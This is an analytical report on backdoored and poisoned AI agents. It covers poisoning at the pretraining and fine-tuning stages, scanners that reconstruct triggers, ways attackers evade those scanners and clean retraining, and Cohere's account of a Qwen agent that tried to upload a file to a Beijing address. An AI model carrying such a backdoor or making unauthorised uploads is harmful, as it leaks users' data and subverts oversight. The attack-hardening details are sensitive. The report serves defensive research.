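In the main experiment, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained that first name, and never otherwise. Training longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

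Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. It mostly links German to the task, which does not occur in ordinary conversation, so the German never shows. Clean number lists rule out the task and leave the name as the only explanation. In their simplified mathematical model, the strength of the backdoor is

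$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. Resistance is much greater for the trigger, because a name is such a small part of the prompt.

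With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, training on only 5,000 poisoned examples gives $L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30)$, or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples reduces the last term in the denominator from 30 to 0.015 and raises $L$ to 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated ($q = 0$), $L$ stays at 3%. Likewise, in the experiments, the German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean number lists.

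This means a developer who buys traces can't check them reliably by training a trial agent on the supplier's traces alone. That test could miss a backdoor that then appears when the developer mixes the traces with clean ones of the same kind, so the trial has to use the full mixture.

Replacing most of a fully poisoned dataset with clean examples can also produce a worse model than replacing none of it. Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The backdoor did not work when all or none of the examples were poisoned, but it worked 59% of the time when 30% were. Replacing enough examples still prevents the backdoor from working, because it needed about 500 poisoned examples however much clean data surrounded them.

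It is unclear how far this applies to the retail and web attacks, in which the poisoned traces show the leak openly. The closest comparison is an image experiment in which Clarke and colleagues put a small white patch on the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The patch worked almost every time on those digits, with or without clean data. On digits that had never been poisoned, clean data raised the patch's success from 10% to 61%. By analogy, if only the traces of returns were poisoned, a shop's agent might learn to leak data during returns whatever else is in the dataset, while the clean traces might affect whether it also leaks during address changes. Nobody has tested this on agents, and the language models in these experiments were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

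Pallakonda and colleagues found a related effect in command-line agents. Clean data did not affect whether the agents learned the backdoor, but it helped keep the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored agents misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 misbehaved that rarely, and the others would have been much easier to catch.

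Clarke and colleagues propose removing features that reveal where an example came from, such as a supplier's template or a tag naming the model that wrote it, before mixing data from different sources. They have not tested the idea. It could stop a supplier's formatting from becoming a trigger, but it would not remove triggers that customers type themselves, such as "sneakers".

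## A backdoor planted in the text a model first learns from

A developer who screens every fine-tuning trace can still end up with a backdoored agent, because the base model may have learned the backdoor from its pretraining text. Much of that text comes from the public web, so an attacker needs no access to the developer's data or computers. Hu and colleagues found that such a backdoor survived entirely clean later training and reached a working command-line agent, which handles requests by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor worked more often in larger models.

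### From web text to a command-line agent

Earlier experiments had tested only chatbots. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then trained them as assistants on clean data. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards, including one that made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist.

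An agent's backdoor has to survive more training than a chatbot's and produce an exact command. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data only, first on about 144,000 examples of command-line tasks, general questions and safe answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

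The malicious action was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the harm can change long after training. Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations with an agent, while others stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. With an everyday trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 93% of requests after training on the prose documents and on 3% after training on the conversations. A filter that looks for the format of a conversation would therefore miss the more effective version. The results below are all for the prose version, which used roughly 500,000 short documents.

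### How often the agents issued the command

Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was a kind of text that people at a targeted organisation would naturally include in their requests. The researchers tested each agent on about 1,000 requests, with 32 attempts at each. The table gives averages over three training runs, with the range in brackets.

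| Parameters | Everyday trigger: at least once in 32 attempts | Everyday trigger: single attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6%) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0–3.6%) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

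The middle model's backdoor worked in 10.9% of single attempts, and 52% of requests produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every attempt had carried a 10.9% chance, the second figure would have been nearly 98%, by the formula $1-(1-p)^{32}$, where $p$ is the chance per attempt. It was lower because the chance varied between requests and between training runs. About half of the requests never produced the command, and the others produced it in about 21% of attempts. The 52% alone could also describe a backdoor that works about one time in fifty, because small chances add up over 32 attempts.

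Even without this allowance, the largest model issued the command in half of all single attempts with the everyday trigger. The rare string worked much less often, but it was also tested on different requests. The everyday trigger appeared in requests to set up software or machines, where downloading and running a program can be a normal step. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking files, and Hu and colleagues had removed download and installation requests from that set. Some of the gap between 93% and 10% may therefore come from the difference in tasks.

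In these tests, Hu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the command appeared in the agent's response, without running it. A second model classified 98.5% of a sample of commands from the everyday-trigger tests as ones that would have worked as written. Each test also covered only one response, so it is unclear how the backdoor would behave late in a long task.

### Why clean test scores reveal nothing

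The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After all later training, they matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of a set of command-line requests, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Poisoning should have little effect on these scores, because the poison replaces only a thousandth of the training text and the behaviour it teaches depends on the trigger.

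The malicious action almost never appeared without that trigger. None of the fully trained agents issued the command on the 300 requests used to measure command-line ability. If the everyday trigger occurs in one ordinary request in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 random requests once each on the largest model would have about a 5% chance of seeing the command. The tester would then have to recognise it as malicious.

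Testing the base model before fine-tuning is no safer. With the everyday trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once on 2.9% of requests after pretraining, but on 55.9% after clean fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent receives requests. Clean fine-tuning taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable. A company could therefore test a downloaded base model, find nothing, and still build a dangerous agent from it.

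The targeted organisation is more likely than an outside tester to find an everyday trigger, because the trigger appears in its own requests. If it ran the largest agent on ten such requests in an isolated environment and recorded every command, it would have a more than 99% chance of seeing the malicious command at least once, assuming the average success rate. This test would not reveal a trigger that is a rare string the attacker has not yet used.

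It is also unclear whether the agent would issue the command on setup requests that lack the everyday trigger. For their trigger-free comparisons, Hu and colleagues instead used the general command-line requests and the tasks from the rare-string test. If the agent also issued the command on other setup requests, the backdoor would harm more users but be easier to find.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

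Half a million documents is a lot to get into a training set, but a simpler backdoor needed only 250 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

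Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models hard to poison. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set gives little protection, and attackers have more places to publish poisoned documents.

However, when Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, covering all three model sizes, no agent issued the command. One difference is that the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and those used against the agents only about 200. A run with 2,500 of the shorter documents is a closer match, with about 500,000 poisoned tokens compared with 420,000 in the gibberish experiments. In that run, the rare string made the 4-billion-parameter agent issue the command at least once on 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single attempts. An exact command that lasts through an agent's whole training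 therefore seems much harder to plant than gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish straight after pretraining and did not test whether it would survive realistic later training.

The number of documents does not fully explain the agent results either. With 50,000 documents, the rare string worked on 0.8% of requests to a 4-billion-parameter agent, but on 20.8% of requests to a 1.7-billion-parameter agent that had learned from less clean text. Hu and colleagues ran each setting only once, and judging by the ranges in the table, chance could account for much of the difference.

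### From small models to large ones

Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because the attack succeeded more often with each increase in model size. The worry is reasonable, but it extrapolates from three small models to models orders of magnitude larger.

Other experiments found mixed effects of model size. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted a preference for one company over its rival in models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference by about 19 percentage points in both the smallest and the largest model. After fine-tuning on clean data, 7.4 points remained in the smallest but only 2.6 in the largest. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to leak their instructions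 after poisoning, but saw no clear effect of size on their other attacks.

The kind of behaviour planted may explain some of this disagreement. The preference that Graf and colleagues planted had no trigger, so ordinary training examples could weaken it. Clean examples without the trigger would do little to weaken a backdoor, as in the shopping experiments. Nobody has tested this explanation by planting both behaviours in the same large models.

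Commercial training also differs from these experiments in ways that could help or hurt an attacker. Hu and colleagues did not include the stage of high-quality text that developers increasingly add between pretraining and fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The count of 250 documents therefore gives large developers a reason to check their data, but it is not an estimate of what it would take to backdoor their agents.

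### What tracing the text could achieve

Hu and colleagues discuss defences but do not test any. They think checking an agent's commands before they run is more practical than guaranteeing clean pretraining text, because a filter would have to catch nearly all of the poison. However, in their single runs with the rare string, cutting the poisoned documents from about 500,000 to 50,000 reduced the attack's success against the largest agent from 20% of requests to 0.8%. A filter that caught 90% of the poison might therefore be worth having, although the 20.8% result for the smaller agent shows that it would not be reliable.

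Poisoned prose can look like any other technical document, so the text alone may not give a filter much to work with. Provenance, the record of where a document came from and who could have written it, gives developers something else to check. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in the comment sections of web pages would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9% of planted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed a standard set of filters:

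$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 750 pages for each one that got through. Placing 500,000 poisoned documents would require trying roughly 370 million pages, which seems impractical, but placing 2,500 would require about 2 million. A typical comment would also be too short to hold a 200-token document, since comments in the study averaged fewer than 40 words.

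Graf and colleagues suggest that developers filter comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare copies of a page from different dates to find newly added comments. These measures are untested, and they would not stop an attacker who publishes on their own websites.

Records of origin are most useful for datasets with a fixed original version. For datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) added integrity checks to a popular download tool. The checks compare each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original, so the developer can discard any file that has changed.

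*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, recommends fingerprints and signed records of every change. It acknowledges that crawled web pages have no trusted original to compare them with. As with shared add-ons, a fingerprint cannot show that the original was harmless.

The guidance suggests trusting crawled text only when it appears on many websites. Developers would need to check that those sites are independent, because an attacker who publishes thousands of documents can fake agreement. The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, but later results from Souly and colleagues cast doubt on this advice.

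Tracing would be more useful once someone had seen the malicious command. Every successful attack in the agent experiments used the same server address, so a developer could search the training text for it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds exact matches between a model's output and 4.6 trillion tokens of training text in about 4.5 seconds, often with the source page. With such a search, a developer could find the other poisoned documents, block their sources and identify other models trained on them. However, a match does not prove that a document caused the behaviour, and removing the document does not remove the backdoor from a model already trained on it.

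The search would be less useful if the malicious action varied. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace struggled to find the source of longer passages of code with renamed variables. A backdoor that wrote a different security flaw into each project could also escape an exact search. *Winter Soldier* (2025) shows a more basic limit, because a model learned to produce a secret sequence that appeared nowhere in its training text.

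### Who could do the tracing

Anthropic, which took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because an attacker must choose the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the model. But only a defender who has the training text can fully use that advantage. The developers of the OLMo models publish their training text, so outsiders can search it, but many other developers keep theirs private. A bank or hospital that buys a finished agent usually has to rely on the model's developer to inspect the training text.

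The NSA guidance advises buyers to ask model developers to certify that their training data contains no known compromised material. Such a certificate would help once someone had identified a poisoned source, but it would not cover undiscovered attacks. Buyers could also ask whether the developer keeps a searchable copy of each model's training text, and whether an independent auditor may search it.

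European law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Since August 2026, developers who fail to do so have risked fines, but those whose models were released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs. The summary is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights. It does not list individual pages, and it might leave out the domains of little-used websites that host a few thousand poisoned documents.

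## Testing whether a given model carries a backdoor

A bank, hospital or shop that downloads an open-weight model gets the parameters but usually not the training text, so it can only test the finished model. In February 2026, Microsoft released research on a scanner for this purpose, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). The scanner uses only the model's files and requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the malicious action.

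The scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger, whereas many detectors produce only a score. The bank's staff can then add the suspected trigger phrase to ordinary requests and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Signs that a model has learned a trigger

Language models memorise parts of their training text, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models memorised the poisoned examples more strongly than the clean ones. When given only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, the models often wrote out whole poisoned examples. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model.

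A trigger also changes how a poisoned model processes its input. For each token, the model gives every earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much the earlier token influences the result. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens gave weight mainly to one another, and the rest of the request gave very little weight to the trigger's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues interpret this as the model handling the trigger almost separately from the request. The trigger also made the reply more predictable and very different from the reply to the same request without it.

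An inexact copy of the trigger often worked too. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor. A scanner that has only part of the trigger can therefore still expose a poisoned model.

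### How the scanner reconstructs a trigger

The scanner collects 510 outputs from the model, varying the settings that control how the model chooses words. It groups similar outputs and looks for fragments that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping fragments and keeps those from the largest group. This leaves a short list of phrases to try, since trying every combination of tokens in the model's vocabulary would be impossible.

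Next, the scanner puts each candidate phrase $x$ in front of a small set $P$ of ordinary prompts and calculates a score:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr].$$

$L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention that the tokens of the prompt $p$ give to the candidate. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is mainly the entropy of the reply, which is zero when the model puts all probability on one token at each step and rises as more continuations become plausible. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual reply to $p$ unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the importance of each part. A real trigger should lower all three parts, so the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

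The ten candidates with the lowest scores go through a final test. For a backdoor that always produces the same sentence, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A normal model gives 24 different answers. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

### How many backdoors the scanner found

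Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, the trigger was an artificial marker that made the model repeat a hostile sentence. In the other six, a line stating the year made the model write code with security flaws.

| Model | Fixed sentence: found | Insecure code: found |
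|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 | not tested |
| **Total** | **36 of 41** | **5 of 6** |

The scanner found more fixed-sentence backdoors than either of two earlier methods. One of those, ICLScan, detected the backdoors only when the researchers gave it full information about the malicious behaviour.

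For three of the five fixed-sentence backdoors that the scanner missed, its top candidate for the trigger was a piece of the hostile sentence. The scanner had extracted evidence of the poisoning but listed the malicious output as a possible trigger. Someone reading the list of candidates would probably have noticed this, so a bank should keep the leaked text as well as the verdict.

The 88% detection rate for fixed sentences is less general than it looks, because all 41 models had the same trigger and hostile sentence and differed only in the underlying model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The researchers also poisoned half of the training examples for the models they made, which probably helped those models memorise the trigger. By comparison, Yang and colleagues poisoned at most 2.6% of the traces when they trained their shopping agents on agent traces alone.

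The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but 13 is a small number. If an event never happens in $n$ independent trials, the highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% confidence level is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 13 trials, this gives about 21%. A model repository that screened 10,000 clean models could get about 2,000 false alarms. Each alarm would be easier to check than a score alone, because it would include a phrase and the replies that phrase caused.

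Results from another scanner show why a larger set of clean models matters. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested it on three backdoored and five clean models, and it labelled clean models "suspicious" because they contained some unusual features. If every model a hospital was considering received that label, the hospital would learn very little from the scan.

### Everyday triggers and tool calls

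Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test agents. Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response. An agent's backdoor may instead have an everyday word as its trigger and produce a tool call that varies with the task. This could cause problems at each stage of the scan.

The first stage may not extract an everyday trigger from the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that activated when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 short outputs sampled from the model, only one related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The experiment used a single sampling setting, so Microsoft's 510 settings might have found more. A scanner might also extract the word "sneakers" from a shopping agent but not flag it, because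 the agent's clean traces mention sneakers too.

The attention pattern may also be weaker in agents. A model that always repeats one hostile sentence can ignore the rest of the request, but a shopping agent must still use the size, colour and price to buy a plausible pair of shoes. The pattern was less clear in the models that wrote insecure code, whose replies depended partly on the request.

The final test would need the largest changes, because putting "sneakers" in front of a question about the capital of France gives an agent nothing to buy. A shop would have to place each candidate trigger in simulated shopping tasks, run the agent with its tools, and compare the tool calls with those from the same tasks without the candidate. It would also have to put candidates in web pages and tool results, because a trigger can be in an observation. Testing ten candidates in 20 tasks and two positions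 would take 400 runs, which many companies could afford, but it would be harder to make sure the ten include the actual trigger.

A fixed malicious command should be easier to find. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and model files can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of the researchers also developed the scanner. If such an agent always issued the same command, its output would be nearly as predictable as the hostile sentence. The scanner would still need a final test in which the agent could issue commands.

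Attackers have other ways to avoid the scanner. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that backdoor research has moved from odd-looking triggers towards natural phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial reconstructions useless.

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers also showed that small edits to a model's parameters can plant a backdoor without retraining, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. This method needs no poisoned examples, so the first stage of the scan may have none to extract from the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that the most capable AI agents can spot such edits by examining the parameters.

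Other detectors that read the parameters have been less dependable. Boisvert and colleagues tried one on retail and web agents, and it flagged nearly every harmless task. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that identifies part of the trigger without running the model. It succeeded on all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on none of 16 when the attacker knew which parts of the model it examined. Evading detection did not weaken the attack in the eight models where the attacker only added noise.

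These limits affect how much a clean scan should reassure a bank. Suppose a quarter of the backdoors in circulation resemble those Microsoft tested, and the scanner catches 88% of that quarter and none of the rest. A clean result would then remove only about 22% of the original risk.

### Whether a tester must know the attacker's aim

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue, in a post on the forum LessWrong, that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. An ordinary model follows many conditional rules, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with an instruction to do so. A search for any phrase that changes the model's behaviour would therefore produce many false alarms.

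Microsoft claims that its scanner needs no knowledge of the malicious action, but in practice the scanner's final test relies on assumptions about that action. The version for fixed sentences looks for identical replies, while the version for insecure code uses coding tasks and a program that finds security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues also weighted the three parts of the score differently in the two versions. A defender who doesn't know what action to expect would have to run both versions, and would need another test for malicious tool calls.

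A bank can meet this requirement by listing the actions it fears most, such as a payment to a new account or a message that sends customer records to an outside server. It can then count how often each candidate phrase causes one of them. A shop worried about biased purchases has a harder task because it does not know which brand an attacker might favour.

Knowing what a backdoor is meant to do does not make its trigger easy to find. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In one group, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. They then tried to recover the trigger with access to the parameters but not the training data.

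The simplest method tested about 12,000 tokens, along with a list of likely triggers, and measured how often each caused the behaviour. In most models, the planted trigger scored highly, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. A second method, GCG, repeatedly adjusted a piece of text to make the behaviour more likely. It found general jailbreaks but never the trigger, and a modified version did no better. The best method measured how sharply each token disturbed the parameters involved in refusing harmful requests. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

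That 42% is not comparable with the scanner's 88%, because Microsoft counted a backdoor as found if any reconstructed phrase set it off. On Llama-3.1-8B, two phrases that barely resembled the trigger worked every time. Hughes and colleagues counted only the planted trigger. Their stricter standard makes sense for harmful requests, because a clean model can also have phrases that make it comply, so finding one does not show that anyone poisoned it. But for a bank, any harmless-looking phrase that makes an agent send money to a stranger would be reason enough to reject the model.

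Hughes and colleagues also found that backdoored models often differed from clean ones in other ways. They were easier to jailbreak, and their accuracy on a test of truthful answers ranged from 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than a cleanly trained model's. But careful attackers may avoid these side effects, since the agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining scored almost the same as clean ones.

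Triggers based on meaning are even harder to find. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as the year being 2028, which users could express in many ways. They knew the malicious action and searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce it. The method identified triggers in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to name its own trigger.

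A defender may not need to know the trigger if they can detect when the backdoor activates. Matsuoka cites experiments in which a simple classifier was applied to the internal activity of deliberately backdoored models. Although trained without examples containing the trigger, it ranked a triggered example as more suspicious than a normal one over 99% of the time. The models were not agents, though, and measurements of internal activity worked badly on the shopping, retail and web agents described earlier.

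### A Qwen agent's attempted upload

In October 2026, companies had to judge a model that had done something suspicious without any known trigger. The Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba, in an isolated environment. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model tried to upload a file to a storage address in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. The test environment blocked the connection.

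KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports more than three million downloads of the model since its release in August. Many companies run such models on their own servers because they assume their data cannot leave the company, but an agent with network access can send it out.

Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, describes a test in which the agent had to write a rule to detect someone downloading and running a malicious script. The agent first looked at temporary files, the available programs and the network settings. It then issued a command to upload a short test text that contained none of this information. Cohere saw this behaviour less than once in 100,000 evaluation calls, and when it repeated the prompt, the model wrote the requested rule.

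Several developers thought Cohere had overreacted. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, guessed that the upload was left over from training. Others suggested that the agent was generating network activity to test its rule. That is possible, but the rule was meant to detect a download followed by execution, so an upload would not have tested it. Cohere accepts that the model may have learned to repeat network requests from harmless training examples.

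The destination does not prove that anyone intended to steal data, because Alibaba runs a large cloud service and its model's training data could have included many of that service's addresses. When Franzen checked the storage address after Cohere's announcement, the service reported that it did not exist. It may have existed during the test, and nobody has established who controlled it. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, has not published the same test on other models, so there is no way to tell whether Qwen is unusual. Alibaba had not commented by 27 October.

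Cohere released the trace and a script for reproducing the test, so others could examine the incident. Three days after the announcement, the security company Check Point published *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), for which it replayed the upload 64 times.

### What 64 replays can show

Check Point gave the model the recorded trace, cut off in the upload command after the test text but before the address, and let it finish. Wes (2026) reports in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the 64 completions contained 52 different destinations. Some were invalid, and others looked like addresses on a local network.

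This is evidence against a simple backdoor that always sends data to one server. If 52 different destinations appeared in 64 completions, none can have appeared more than 13 times (about 20%). Allowing for chance, the true share for any address chosen in advance, such as the one in Beijing, is probably no more than about 30%. By contrast, every successful attack by Hu and colleagues' command-line agents used the same server. An attacker would also gain nothing from uploads to addresses that do not exist.

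In its replays, Check Point gave the model an unfinished upload command, which a clean model might also complete with a plausible address. The replays therefore measure where an upload would go once it had begun, but not how often the model would begin one.

A second Check Point experiment started earlier in the trace, though still within a tool call. Swapping the order in which a command checked for two download programs changed how often the model then used one of them to contact the network. The outcome of a replay can therefore depend strongly on small details of the recorded trace. Cohere's follow-up tests had a similar weakness, because the researchers supplied partial reasoning and commands that made network requests more likely.

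Measuring how often the agent begins an upload requires fresh runs of the original task. If 64 independent runs produced no uploads, the formula used for the clean models would give

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/64} \approx 4.6\%.$$

An agent that uploaded data in one run out of 25 could therefore pass the test. Cohere's observed rate was far lower. If an upload occurred in one run out of 100,000, 64 runs would have a 0.064% chance of showing it, and a tester would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. However, Cohere counted calls across its evaluations, so the rate for this task could be higher.

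The 4.6% limit also applies only to the conditions in the replays. If the replays don't include a backdoor's trigger, running more of them would make the estimate for untriggered tasks more precise but would not help detect the backdoor.

If the trigger is present, even a few runs can reveal a reliable backdoor. One that works 97% of the time, like the one in the retail agent of Boisvert and colleagues, has only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of not appearing in two independent runs. Since Qwen behaved normally when Cohere repeated the prompt, that prompt probably does not contain the trigger for such a reliable backdoor. A less reliable one is harder to exclude. With a rare trigger, the largest agent of Hu and colleagues issued the attacker's command in 1.8% of single attempts. At that rate, there is still a 31% chance that the command would never appear in 64 runs with the trigger present.

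The trigger could also have been in something the agent read during the task, such as a temporary file. Repeating the user's prompt might not reproduce that. Researchers could test this better by restarting the agent from the full recorded trace, just before it decided to upload anything, and removing one possible cue at a time. Running other models from the same point would show whether the behaviour was specific to Qwen. If removing one detail reliably stopped the uploads, and other models never made them, a backdoor would be much more plausible. Researchers would still need evidence that someone had planted it, since ordinary training can also link a behaviour to a cue.

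Wes concludes that the evidence points to an unsafe action but does not prove a backdoor, and advises against giving the model broad authority until someone has investigated further. That is a reasonable policy for a bank or hospital, because an unauthorised upload of customer records would do the same damage whether an attacker had planted the behaviour or the model had picked it up by accident. A company that still suspects a backdoor but cannot find a trigger can also try retraining the model, since some removal methods do not require knowing the trigger.

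## Retraining banking and office agents to remove an unknown backdoor

Early attempts to train backdoors away suggested that ordinary training would not be enough. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in agents that manage an operating system or shop online, then fine-tuned the agents on clean traces of the same tasks. Across three models with up to 13 billion parameters, the backdoors still worked in at least 90% of triggered tasks.

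*Sleeper Agents* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about safety training, which teaches a model to be helpful and harmless. Its backdoors made models write insecure code and stayed active through reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers, according to Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*.

Zhan and colleagues had more success with clean fine-tuning. Their backdoored coding agents uploaded a file of credentials after reading a certain comment in the code. Fine-tuning on 5,000 clean coding traces cut the attack success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model, and reinforcement learning afterwards barely changed those rates. Even at 7%, an agent that encountered the trigger in 20 independent tasks would have a 77% chance of uploading the file at least once. Clean fine-tuning had hardly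 any effect on the retail and web agents of Boisvert and colleagues. Nobody has established why the results differ.

An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to withstand clean training. Zhan and colleagues did this by giving a backdoored 7-billion-parameter model extra training before releasing it. After all the developer's training, the attack still worked 76% of the time, compared with 20% without the preparation.

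### Adding a backdoor in order to remove one

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Gabriel Huang and colleagues, August 2026) tested a less obvious method. The defender plants a second backdoor, with a trigger the defender knows, and then trains the agent to ignore that trigger in the hope that the attacker's backdoor will disappear too.

The idea came from work on language models without tools. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, planted new backdoors in models that already had one, and found that the old and new triggers produced similar activity in the model's last layer. They think the new training also overwrites the model's response to the old trigger. If both triggers now lead to the same response, correcting it for one should correct it for the other. The correction minimises

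$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\ell(f(x),y)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)}\bigl[\ell(f(x'),y)\bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an ordinary request, $x'$ is a request that contains the defender's trigger, and $y$ is the proper response. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the model is from giving that response. The first term preserves normal behaviour and the second teaches the model to ignore the trigger. In tests on judging the sentiment of short texts, this method reduced the average attack success rate to between 3% and 6%, depending on the model, compared with between 41% and 90% after ordinary clean fine-tuning.

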